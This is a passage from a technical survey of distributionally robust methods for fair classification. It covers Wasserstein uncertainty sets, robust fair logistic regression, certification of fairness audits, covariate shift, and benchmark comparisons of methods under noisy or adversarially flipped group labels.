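Most of these methods use a Wasserstein ball, and Konti and colleagues use one for each group. A ball of radius ρ contains every distribution that the opponent can produce by moving people's features an average distance of at most ρ. With 1,000 people and a radius of 0.01, the total movement is at most 10 units. The opponent could move 10 people by one unit each or 100 people by a tenth of a unit each.

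A chi-square ball contains only reweighted versions of the observed data. If nobody in the training data earns $30,100, no chi-square ball contains a population in which somebody does, even if many people earn $30,000. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, prefer Wasserstein balls for this reason. A total variation ball can also contain new kinds of people, but total variation distance doesn't depend on how similar they are to the people in the data. Replacing an income of $30,000 with $30,100 uses up as much of the ball's radius as replacing it with $300,000. In a Wasserstein ball, the larger change uses up 2,700 times as much.

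### Distributionally robust fair logistic regression

Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, apply such a ball to logistic regression, which gives a person with features x a probability h(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·x)) of a positive outcome. Their fairness criterion is a version of equality of opportunity. The developer chooses β to minimise the following sum under the worst distribution in the ball:

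average log loss + η · | average of log h(x) over truly positive members of A − the same average for B |

The number η sets the weight of fairness. The logarithm makes the problem convex, which it would not be with a gap in approval rates or average probabilities.

The log loss of a truly positive person is −log h(x), so the fairness term only changes the weight on that person's loss. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of the whole population who are truly positive members of A and of B. If B's truly positive members have the lower average log h(x), they get a weight of 1 + η/p_B and A's get 1 − η/p_A. The problem stays convex as long as no weight can become negative, whichever group has the lower average. This requires η to be no larger than the smaller of p_A and p_B, so the fairness term can at most double anyone's weight. In the running example of 900 people in A and 100 in B, with half of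 each group truly positive, the limit on η is 0.05. At that limit, B's truly positive members get a weight of 2 and A's get about 0.89.

The developer also decides what the opponent may change. Taskesen and colleagues define the distance between two records as the distance between their features, plus κ_A if the groups differ and κ_Y if the outcomes differ. Setting either κ to infinity expresses absolute trust in the corresponding label, because the opponent then cannot change it. The opponent must also keep the observed share of each combination of group and outcome.

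The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a dual form reduces the search to a finite problem. With absolute trust in the labels, the worst-case average of a loss ℓ is

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + average over people of the maximum over x′ of ( ℓ(x′) − λ · distance(x, x′) ) ]

Here λ is the penalty for moving someone by one unit. In logistic regression, a person's log loss rises by at most ‖β‖ per unit of movement, where ‖β‖ measures the size of the coefficients. If λ is at least ‖β‖, the opponent gains nothing by moving people, and the inner maximum is the current loss. If λ is smaller, the opponent can gain without limit by moving someone far enough. The best λ is therefore ‖β‖, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus ρ‖β‖.

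With the fairness term, the extra penalty becomes ρ‖β‖(1 + η/p_j) when group j is behind. For trusted labels, robustness therefore means penalising large coefficients, a standard form of regularisation, and the radius sets the strength of the penalty. If κ_A and κ_Y are finite, the programme needs a few more constraints per person, one for each group and outcome that the opponent could assign, but it remains convex and standard software can solve it.

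Taskesen and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with only 150 training examples each. They tuned the radius on validation data and set both κ values to 0.5, so the opponent could change some labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the gap in true positive rates in percentage points.

| | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: fair | Accuracy: fair and robust | Gap: plain | Gap: fair | Gap: fair and robust |
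|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 78 | 78 | 78 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Adult | 80 | 80 | 79 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| COMPAS | 65 | 65 | 58 | 25 | 24 | 11 |
| Arrhythmia | 63 | 62 | 61 | 17 | 12 | 7 |

On Drug and COMPAS, almost all of the improvement came from the robust part of the method. However, the robust classifier's gaps varied by 4 to 7 points between runs, and its accuracy on COMPAS fell by 7 points, more than the "marginal loss" the abstract describes. An earlier fair classifier without a Wasserstein ball did about as well on COMPAS, with an accuracy of 58% and a gap of 12 points. The training and test data came from the same sources, so the experiment mainly shows that the method helps with small samples and does not test how it would perform in another state or hospital.

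### How large to make the radius

The effect of the radius is easiest to see for a classifier that has already been trained. With trusted labels, the opponent widens the gap by moving truly positive people across the decision boundary. Each person has to be moved by their distance to the boundary, and the radius limits the total distance. Each move changes the true positive rate of the person's group by one over the number of truly positive members. Taskesen and colleagues prove that the opponent does best by starting with the people who give the largest change per unit of distance and continuing until it reaches the limit.

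In the running example, group B has 50 truly positive members, so each one moved changes its rate by 2 points, compared with 0.22 points for A's 450. Consider two classifiers:

- Classifier C errs on 8% of people and approves 90% of the truly positive members of each group. Of the 45 it approves in B, 5 are 0.1 units from the boundary and 10 are 0.3 units from it. All other truly positive people are one unit away.
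- Classifier D errs on 10% of people and approves 90% of the truly positive members of A and 86% of those in B. All of them are one unit from the boundary.

Suppose the developer accepts a gap of up to 15 points and picks the more accurate of the classifiers whose worst-case gap is within this limit.

| Radius | Worst-case gap, C | Worst-case gap, D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | C |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 5 | C |
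| 0.0035 | 30 | 11 | D |
| 0.0085 | 40 | 21 | Neither |

If the population later shifts by 0.0035, a developer who planned for a radius of 0.0005 could face a gap of 30 points. A developer who planned for 0.0085 would have had to reject both classifiers, although D would have been good enough. The right radius depends on how far the population will move, which developers cannot learn from the training data. These radii are small because they are averages over all 1,000 people, while the opponent concentrates the whole shift on a few members of B.

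Limiting the average distance also lets the opponent move a few people a long way. *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto, 2021) instead limits how far any one person can move. Under a limit of 0.3 units, classifier C has a worst-case gap of 30 points and classifier D keeps its gap of 4. The exact training problem includes yes-or-no variables, which make it slow to solve on large datasets, so the paper also gives a convex version based on the hinge loss.

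### Auditing with a finite sample

An auditor can use the same calculation to check someone else's classifier. Ehyaei and colleagues first showed how unreliable an ordinary audit can be. For each of eight datasets, they drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people, trained a classifier on each sample and measured its fairness. The results varied widely, especially for a dataset of home-equity credit applications, and they also varied when the team trained one classifier and redrew only the people used to measure its fairness.

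Chance alone can shift a measured rate by several percentage points in a group with 50 truly positive members. If the other group has 450 truly positive members and the true rate is 80% in both groups, about one in 20 audits would still show a gap of 12 points or more.

Ehyaei and colleagues therefore report the worst-case gap over a Wasserstein ball around the sample. They prove that if the sample is large enough and the radius exceeds α/√N, where N is the sample size, then with high probability the worst-case gap is at least as large as the population gap. The guarantee holds for every classifier in the family at once, so it also covers a classifier chosen after seeing the data. To allow for a later shift of size δ, they use a radius of δ + α/√N.

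The usual proof technique needs a ball large enough to contain the true distribution. With ten features, halving the required radius takes about 1,000 times as much data, whereas halving α/√N under the new theorem takes only four times as much.

The weak point is the constant α, which depends on the family of classifiers and the desired confidence, and whose formula starts with a factor of 48. In their main test, Ehyaei and colleagues used samples of 1,000 people and a radius of 0.01, which the theorem would cover only if α were below 0.32. The worst-case figure still exceeded the gap in the full dataset in most of the 10,000 repetitions. This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from one dataset and one type of classifier and is not a guarantee.

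Small groups are also harder to certify. If the auditor limits how far any one person can move, the worst-case gap is at most

measured gap + (share of people within that distance of the boundary) / (size of the smaller set being compared, as a share of the population)

If 1% of people are that close to the boundary, the second term for true positive rates in the running example is 0.01/0.05, or 20 percentage points. It would be 4 points if A and B were the same size.

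The calculation also requires each person's distance to the boundary. This distance has an exact formula for a linear classifier, but the auditor has to approximate it for a neural network. An overestimate would make the classifier look safer than it is.

### Shifts that the certificate leaves out

A valid certificate holds for any future population inside the ball. If the population moves outside the ball, the gap can exceed the certified limit, and an auditor with only the original sample cannot tell whether this has happened.

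Wrong group labels are a separate problem. Ehyaei and colleagues assume absolute trust in groups and outcomes, so their certificate covers only the gap between the recorded groups, and the gap between the true groups may be larger. A finite κ_A, as in the experiments by Taskesen and colleagues, allows for some labelling errors. But the opponent must keep the recorded size of each group, so it can only swap labels between people. The developer also has to guess how many errors to allow for.

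Absolute trust also excludes some ordinary changes. If a recession raises the default rate in group B, the share of people who are in B and would repay falls, so the new population lies outside the ball whatever its radius. A certificate for true positive rates still holds if B's remaining good borrowers resemble the earlier ones, because the rate is an average over only those borrowers. But B's overall approval rate would fall, so a certificate for demographic parity might no longer hold.

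### Fairness under every reweighting

Reweighting the training data can represent a difference between training and deployment data. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) took a classifier with a demographic parity gap of at most 2 points on the COMPAS data and found weights under which the gap was at least 20 points. The weights hardly changed the distribution of each individual feature, so a developer comparing the original and reweighted data one feature at a time would have missed the difference.

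Their method trains a classifier to be fair under every possible set of weights, using one game nested inside another. In the outer game, the opponent chooses weights that raise the loss, and the learner responds with a classifier that is fair under all weights. To find that classifier, the learner plays an inner game like that of Agarwal and colleagues, with a Lagrange multiplier for each combination of a pair of groups and a set of weights on a finite grid.

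The number of multipliers grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, but the algorithm needs to store only one per round because the opponent puts its whole penalty on the single worst violation. To find that violation, the algorithm tries a range of values for each group's total weight and solves a linear programme for each. After a number of rounds proportional to n/ε², the gap is at most 2ε under every set of weights, and the loss is within a multiple of ε of the lowest that any fair classifier can reach.

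This goal is too strict to be useful if the weights are unrestricted. The opponent can put all of group A's weight on one approved person and all of group B's on one refused person, which makes the gap 100 percentage points. A single classifier passes only if it approves everyone in the training data or no one.

To measure robustness in their experiments, Mandal and colleagues let each weight differ from its original value by at most a fraction ε and kept each group's total weight fixed. If a classifier approves half of each group and ε is 20%, the opponent can create a gap of at most 20 points, by raising one group's approval rate to 60% and lowering the other's to 40%. On most of four datasets with about 2,000 people each, the new classifier's gap grew more slowly with ε than those of earlier fair classifiers, including the original game. On the unweighted test data, which represent deployment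 without a shift, accuracy fell by up to 5–10% and fairness was about the same as for the other methods, except on COMPAS.

### When the new population is partly known

A developer sometimes has data on the new population before using the classifier. For example, a lender entering a new region may have the applicants' files but not know who will repay. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the mix of features and groups changes, but people with the same features and group have the same chance of a positive outcome as before.

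The standard correction gives each training example a weight equal to its probability in the new population divided by its probability in the old one. This is unreliable if the populations differ a lot. If one kind of applicant makes up 1% of 1,000 training examples but half of the new population, ten people would receive half the total weight in every estimate.

Rezaei and colleagues instead set up a game over the unknown outcomes. The opponent assigns outcome probabilities to people in the new population to make the log loss as large as possible, but its probabilities must reproduce certain averages in the training data, such as the average income of those who repaid. Without a fairness requirement, the best reply is a logistic regression whose score is multiplied by

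(probability of these features in the training data) / (probability in the new population)

Predictions therefore become less confident for people who were rare in training. If the original score gives a 90% chance of repayment and the ratio is 0.1, the prediction falls to 55%.

True positive rates in the new population depend on outcomes that nobody has seen yet. The method uses the opponent's probabilities to estimate the gap in these rates between groups, and adds it to the loss as a penalty. The opponent's probabilities must also match a first estimate of how many people in each group are truly positive, which keeps them realistic. Demographic parity is simpler because the developer can calculate approval rates directly from the new data.

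On a German credit dataset, two methods that do not account for covariate shift generally produced a wider gap between men's and women's true positive rates as the shift grew. One of them was the threshold correction of Hardt and colleagues. Rezaei and colleagues report that their own method was fairer and more accurate under covariate shift than the alternatives they tested. Their method relies on the relationship between features and outcomes staying the same, so it would not protect a lender against a recession in which applicants with identical files become more likely to default.

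### A method for large datasets

The methods above are slow on large datasets. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn argue that the problem posed by Taskesen and colleagues is hard to solve with fast gradient methods, and that the method of Rezaei and colleagues needs data from the new population. They propose Dr. FERMI, which needs no such data and can be trained on small batches. They prove that it converges with batches of any size.

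It measures unfairness by how strongly predictions depend on group. For demographic parity, the measure is

sum over predictions i and groups j of P(i, j)² / (P(i) · P(j))

This measure equals 1 if predictions and groups are independent, and is larger otherwise. For model 1, which approves 60% of group A and 90% of group B, it is 1.035. The same approval rates would give 1.12 if the groups were equally large, so the measure is less sensitive to the treatment of small groups.

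The uncertainty set contains every table within Euclidean distance ε of the table with entries P(i, j)/√(P(i)P(j)). The squares of these entries add up to the measure, M, so the worst case, the largest value of the measure in the set, is (√M + ε)². For model 1 and ε = 0.1, the worst case is 1.25.

In this simplified ball, the worst case rises and falls with M, so the robust measure ranks models exactly as the ordinary one does, and robustness only strengthens the fairness penalty. The radius ε also describes changes in a table of predictions rather than changes in people. A lender who expects applicants' incomes to fall by 5% could use that forecast to choose a Wasserstein radius, but would find it much harder to use it to choose ε.

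## Measured comparisons of the approaches

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much protecting true groups reduces accuracy when the group labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues found soft assignment almost as accurate as unconstrained training when few of these labels were wrong, but in a later benchmark by other researchers it was inaccurate even when every label was correct.

### Income and credit data with flipped labels

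Wang and colleagues used two datasets, Adult and Credit. Adult has 48,842 people, grouped as white, Black and other, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Credit has 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, in three groups by education, and the task is to predict who will default. On Adult, no group's true positive rate could fall more than five percentage points below the overall rate. On Credit, that limit was three points, and no group's false positive rate could be more than three points above the overall false positive rate.

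To create noise, they picked 10% to 50% of people at random and changed each person's recorded group to one of the other two, also at random. They trained linear classifiers on ten random splits of the data, using the practical algorithm for soft assignment. The table shows error rates on test data, in per cent.

| Labels flipped | Adult, DRO | Adult, soft assignment | Credit, DRO | Credit, soft assignment |
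|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2 | 14.8 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 18.2 |
| 30% | 21.6 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| 40% | 20.9 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| 50% | 21.9 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

Without fairness constraints, the error rate was 14.5% on Adult and 18.0% on Credit. Constraints on the true groups hardly changed these rates. A classifier that always predicts "no" has an error rate of about 24% on Adult and 22% on Credit, so the errors in the table are worse than they look. At 20% noise on Adult, soft assignment kept 87% of the unconstrained classifier's improvement over always predicting "no", while DRO kept 41%. At 50% noise, both kept only about a fifth. On Credit, DRO lost most of the improvement by 10% noise. Soft assignment was slightly worse than DRO at 40% noise, but variation between splits could explain the difference.

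A classifier that always predicts "no" also satisfies the constraints, because its true and false positive rates are zero for every group. As noise grows, the robust constraints rule out more of the useful classifiers, and training moves towards this trivial one.

On average, both methods met the constraints on the true groups or came very close. In four of the 20 combinations of method, dataset and noise level, the worst group exceeded the slack by 0.2 to 0.4 points, always by less than one standard error. But a developer deploys a single classifier, and results varied a lot between splits. For soft assignment on Adult at 30% noise, the standard error was 3.0 points, which over ten splits implies a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so some of those ten classifiers must have missed the constraint by several points.

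Training on the noisy group labels as if they were true kept the error rate low at every noise level, but violations on the true groups grew with the noise. The unconstrained classifier was only slightly unfair, exceeding the slack by 2.3 points on Adult (standard error 1.6) and 2.6 points on Credit (standard error 0.7). At 20% noise on Adult, DRO therefore added 5.5 points of error to remove a violation that might have been due to chance.

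The random flips also violated the group-size condition behind the DRO guarantee. About 9.6% of people in Adult are Black. When 10% of all labels are flipped, 34% of the people recorded as Black belong to other groups, but Wang and colleagues set the radius γ to the mislabelling rate, 10%. The lemma therefore does not prove that the ball contained the true distribution. Soft assignment avoids this problem because it uses the share of each recorded group that truly belongs to each group.

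Wang and colleagues replaced an earlier experiment on street searches by the Boston police with one on the Credit data. NeurIPS reviewers objected that "equality of opportunity" in the police experiment meant an equal chance of being searched. One reviewer argued that the paper implicitly endorsed using past searches to predict whom to search, and noticed that the "true" race in the data appeared to be the officer's description of the person. Another asked for a test with real proxies instead of artificial noise, but the published paper does not include one.

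### A benchmark of 14 classifiers

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared a much wider range of methods. Two of their 14 classifiers had no fairness constraint, seven treated the group labels as correct, three were designed for noisy labels, and two used no group labels. The three designed for noisy labels were Wang and colleagues' two methods and one that trains on group labels deliberately randomised to protect privacy.

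The four tasks were to predict whether people had public health insurance, whether they were employed, whether applicants were admitted to law school, and whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. The first two used Californian census data. The groups were men and women. Ghosh and colleagues flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and ran every classifier ten times at each noise level.

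Even without noise, the accuracy of soft assignment varied between runs on all four datasets, and its fairness varied on three. With noise, its accuracy remained poor and its fairness depended on the dataset and the noise level. The DRO variant for noisy labels was barely affected by noise but was inaccurate on some datasets. Four methods did consistently well:

- exponentiated gradient, the parity game of Agarwal and colleagues
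- sample reweighting, which rebalances the combinations of group and outcome before training
- the privacy-based method
- adversarially reweighted learning, which uses no group labels

Exponentiated gradient and sample reweighting treat the labels as correct, yet they performed better under noise than soft assignment, which was designed for it. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that developers may not always need the more complex noise-tolerant methods.

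Their fairness measure, however, can miss large disparities. It is

½ × [(women's false positive rate − men's) + (women's true positive rate − men's)]

Suppose a lender approves 90% of creditworthy men and 70% of creditworthy women, along with 10% of the men and 30% of the women who will default. The differences of +20 and −20 points cancel, so the measure is zero, although the lender violates equalized odds by 20 points on both rates. Ghosh and colleagues chose this measure because all 14 classifiers could support it.

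Noise levels above 50% are also no harder than the corresponding levels below it. Flipping 90% of binary labels is the same as flipping 10% and then swapping the names of the groups, and a constraint that requires equal rates for two groups does not depend on which group has which name. The hardest level is 50%, where the recorded sex carries no information about the true one.

At 50% noise the recorded groups are random halves of the population, and almost any classifier treats them equally. Exponentiated gradient then has nothing to correct, so if it still scores well on the true groups, the constraint cannot be the reason. It may score well because, like adversarially reweighted learning, it makes decisions without using sex as a feature. Both unconstrained classifiers did use the recorded sex. The benchmark did not include an unconstrained classifier without that feature, which would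 have shown how much of the fairness came from leaving it out.

### Why the results differ

The two studies report largely similar results for DRO with noisy labels. In both, DRO was inaccurate, and its error rate changed little with the noise level, except on Adult at 10% noise. Their results differ mainly on soft assignment.

The runs without noise help to explain this disagreement. When every label is correct, soft assignment allows only weights of 0 and 1, so its constraints are ordinary parity constraints. Poor results at zero noise must therefore come from the way the classifier was trained rather than from the protection against wrong labels.

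Soft assignment's practical algorithm has no convergence proof, so its settings matter. Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates for each part of the algorithm and kept the settings with the lowest validation error among those that met the constraints. They also kept the best model from 750 rounds of training. Ghosh and colleagues report varying only the fairness tolerances of exponentiated gradient and a grid-search version of it, and the privacy level of the privacy-based method. Ghosh and colleagues also found that soft assignment and DRO gave more importance to recorded sex than to other features, which may explain part of the poor performance. Better tuning might have helped, but a method is less useful if it needs careful tuning to work on clean data.

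Group sizes also differed. If men and women are equally numerous, randomly flipping 20% of the group labels leaves 80% of each recorded group correct, and the parity gap between the recorded groups is still 60% of the true gap. In Adult, the same noise leaves only 46% of the recorded Black group correct, so constraints on the recorded groups protect Black people much less. Wang and colleagues also reported the worst violation in any group, so opposite errors couldn't cancel. These differences help to explain why taking noisy labels at face value looked adequate in one study but not the other.

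In a third comparison, Celis and colleagues included soft assignment in the test of denoised constraints described earlier. The labels had random errors that were more common in some groups than in others. The table gives accuracy and the lowest group's false positive rate divided by the highest group's, where 1 means parity. "Naive" constraints treat the noisy labels as true, and "thresholds" is the correction of Hardt and colleagues.

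| | No constraint | Naive | Thresholds | Soft assignment | Denoised constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 80%, 0.45 | 76%, 0.78 | 77%, 0.89 | 70%, 0.76 | 77%, 0.91 |
| Adult, race | 80%, 0.81 | 76%, 0.84 | 80%, 0.90 | 76%, 0.92 | 77%, 0.88 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67%, 0.70 | 67%, 0.72 | 66%, 0.77 | 59%, 0.84 | 60%, 0.82 |
| COMPAS, race | 67%, 0.57 | 56%, 0.86 | – | 56%, 0.85 | 53%, 0.93 |

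Soft assignment was clearly worse than denoised constraints for sex in Adult and about as good in the other three tests, given standard errors of up to 0.23 in the ratios. The threshold correction does not account for noise, yet for race in Adult it was as accurate as the unconstrained classifier and closer to parity. This supports Ghosh and colleagues' point that simple methods can work despite random errors.

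### Are random flips too easy a test?

All three studies flipped labels at random. This may favour simple methods, because random errors only mix the recorded groups, which shrinks the gap between them by a predictable factor. Soft assignment and DRO are designed to protect against the most harmful pattern of errors, so a test with random flips shows the drawbacks of that protection but not its benefits.

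If this explanation is right, methods that ignore noise should do well under random flips and badly when errors depend on outcomes and decisions. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, tested both kinds of error on COMPAS, with men and women as the groups. To produce the second kind, they trained the most accurate fair classifier on the correct labels. They then took people in one group who had received negative predictions from this classifier, starting with those furthest from the decision boundary, and recorded them as members of the other group. This makes the first group's rate of positive predictions look higher than it is.

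With up to 3.5% of each group's labels flipped at random, the threshold correction had a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than any other method tested, including the researchers' own error-tolerant method. That method requires each recorded group to receive enough positive predictions that a limited number of wrong labels cannot change its rate much.

They then flipped 3.5% of labels, choosing people whom the fair classifier had wrongly given negative predictions. The threshold correction had 58% accuracy and a ratio of 0.83 between the groups' positive prediction rates, while the error-tolerant method did better on both, with 61% and 0.91. When they instead flipped the labels of people correctly given negative predictions, the threshold correction was more accurate (65% against 60%) but less fair (0.87 against 0.92). This is fairly direct evidence that testing with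 random flips makes methods that ignore noise look better than they are.

Methods that correct for random noise can also fail when errors are targeted. In a simulation with 1,000 people, the unconstrained classifier was almost perfectly accurate and already met the fairness target. With 5% of labels targeted, denoised constraints lowered accuracy from 100% to 80% and left the ratio unchanged at about 0.8. The error-tolerant method kept accuracy above 99%.

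Another test on COMPAS included soft assignment and Wang and colleagues' DRO. The researchers changed the labels of only about 76 people, 1.75% of the training data. The table shows accuracy and the ratio of the two groups' false positive rates.

| Method | Correct negatives relabelled | Wrong negatives relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 65%, 0.75 | 67%, 0.75 |
| Soft assignment | 64%, 0.87 | 64%, 0.76 |
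| DRO | similar accuracy, at most 0.82 | 65%, 0.84 |
| Error-tolerant method | 60%, 0.92 | 64%, 0.87 |

Soft assignment came closer to parity than DRO in the first test but hardly improved on the unconstrained classifier in the second. In theory, its constraints cover any pattern of errors that fits the known shares, including the pattern in the second test. The weak result may be partly because Wang and colleagues' code limits differences between rates, whereas the table reports ratios. For example, false positive rates of 15% and 20% differ by only five points, but their ratio is 0.75. The practical algorithm may also have failed to find a good classifier.

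Guarding against worst-case errors can make a method lose performance unnecessarily, even when the errors are not random. On Adult, with targeted errors in up to 1.5% of labels, the error-tolerant method's best achievable parity fell faster than that of methods designed for random errors. Celis and colleagues think this was because the targeted errors were not the most harmful possible. They also construct an example in which Wang and colleagues' DRO returns a classifier whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to 50%.

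Random errors can also do serious damage. In the CelebA experiment in *FairSplit*, randomly flipping 30% of the labels removed the whole benefit of fair training. Missing labels did less damage than wrong ones. With 30% of labels missing, fair training still cut the demographic parity gap from 52.8 points to 28.0, and with 70% missing it cut the gap to 46.5. A developer who knows which labels are doubtful may therefore do better to discard them, provided that they do not belong mostly to one kind of person.

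The explanation accounts for some of the accuracy that worst-case methods lose under random flips, but it cannot explain why soft assignment was unstable in runs without noise.

A more realistic test would use errors from an actual proxy. Researchers could infer mortgage applicants' race from their neighbourhood, train on the inferred labels, and measure fairness with the race that applicants reported. Naive constraints and rescaled tolerances could appear to succeed on the inferred groups while leaving a gap between the true ones. Some loss of accuracy would be justified if soft assignment closed that gap and the simpler methods did not.

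The deepfake experiments by Wu and colleagues come closer to this than random flips do, because the demographic attributes in the dataset were inferred. Robust AUC constraints did better than ordinary ones there, but the experiments scored faces, so the result may not hold for tables of personal data.

### DRO without labels in later tests

Papers on newer methods for training without group labels often use DRO as a baseline, and it has generally done poorly. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024), DRO's accuracy ranged from 25% to 84% across four datasets, and on COMPAS it became a uniform classifier, which does not distinguish between people. Martinez and colleagues predicted this kind of collapse for methods that protect very small hidden groups. When DRO lost accuracy, it sometimes noticeably narrowed the gaps between groups.

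*Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (2024) reports a case in which DRO had an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for a simplified version of the paper's own method. The equalized odds gap was 17.2 points for DRO and 11.0 for the simplified method, and the demographic parity gap was 19.0 points for DRO and 13.2 for the simplified method. The paper acknowledges that such gap measures put worst-case methods at a disadvantage, because those methods aim to help the worst-off group and not to equalise rates. Researchers who propose a new method also have more reason to tune it well than to tune its competitors.

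The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of objective. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) compared several forms of DRO, group DRO, fairness methods and standard models on tabular data, and found that tree-based models did well for subgroups. The DRO methods need a loss that works with gradient descent, and standard tree software can't use these losses, so the researchers trained them with neural networks. They could combine exponentiated gradient with trees because it only needs weighted training examples. A developer with tabular data who compares DRO only with an ordinary neural network may therefore miss a tree-based model that does better without any fairness method.

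### Intersecting groups

Whenever a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point compared with ERM, the census audit in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* also checked whether the gap between groups defined by both race and sex widened, or whether accuracy in the worst of those groups fell.

This happened in 94.2% of cases for the threshold correction and 46.9% for the other methods together. As a baseline, two runs of ERM that differed only in their random seed, and therefore in their sampled data, showed the same pattern 55.0% of the time. There is therefore no sign that the other methods caused more hidden harm than rerunning ERM with a different seed.

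The threshold correction caused levelling down rather than harm concentrated in one combined group. It lowered balanced accuracy by 5.7 points in the whole population and by 3.2 points in the worst combined group. An auditor would also have rejected most of these classifiers, since only 1.7% of the cases in which the correction narrowed a gap stayed within one point of ERM's accuracy. In that 1.7%, the rate of hidden harm was 61.7% (confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%, a range that includes the baseline).
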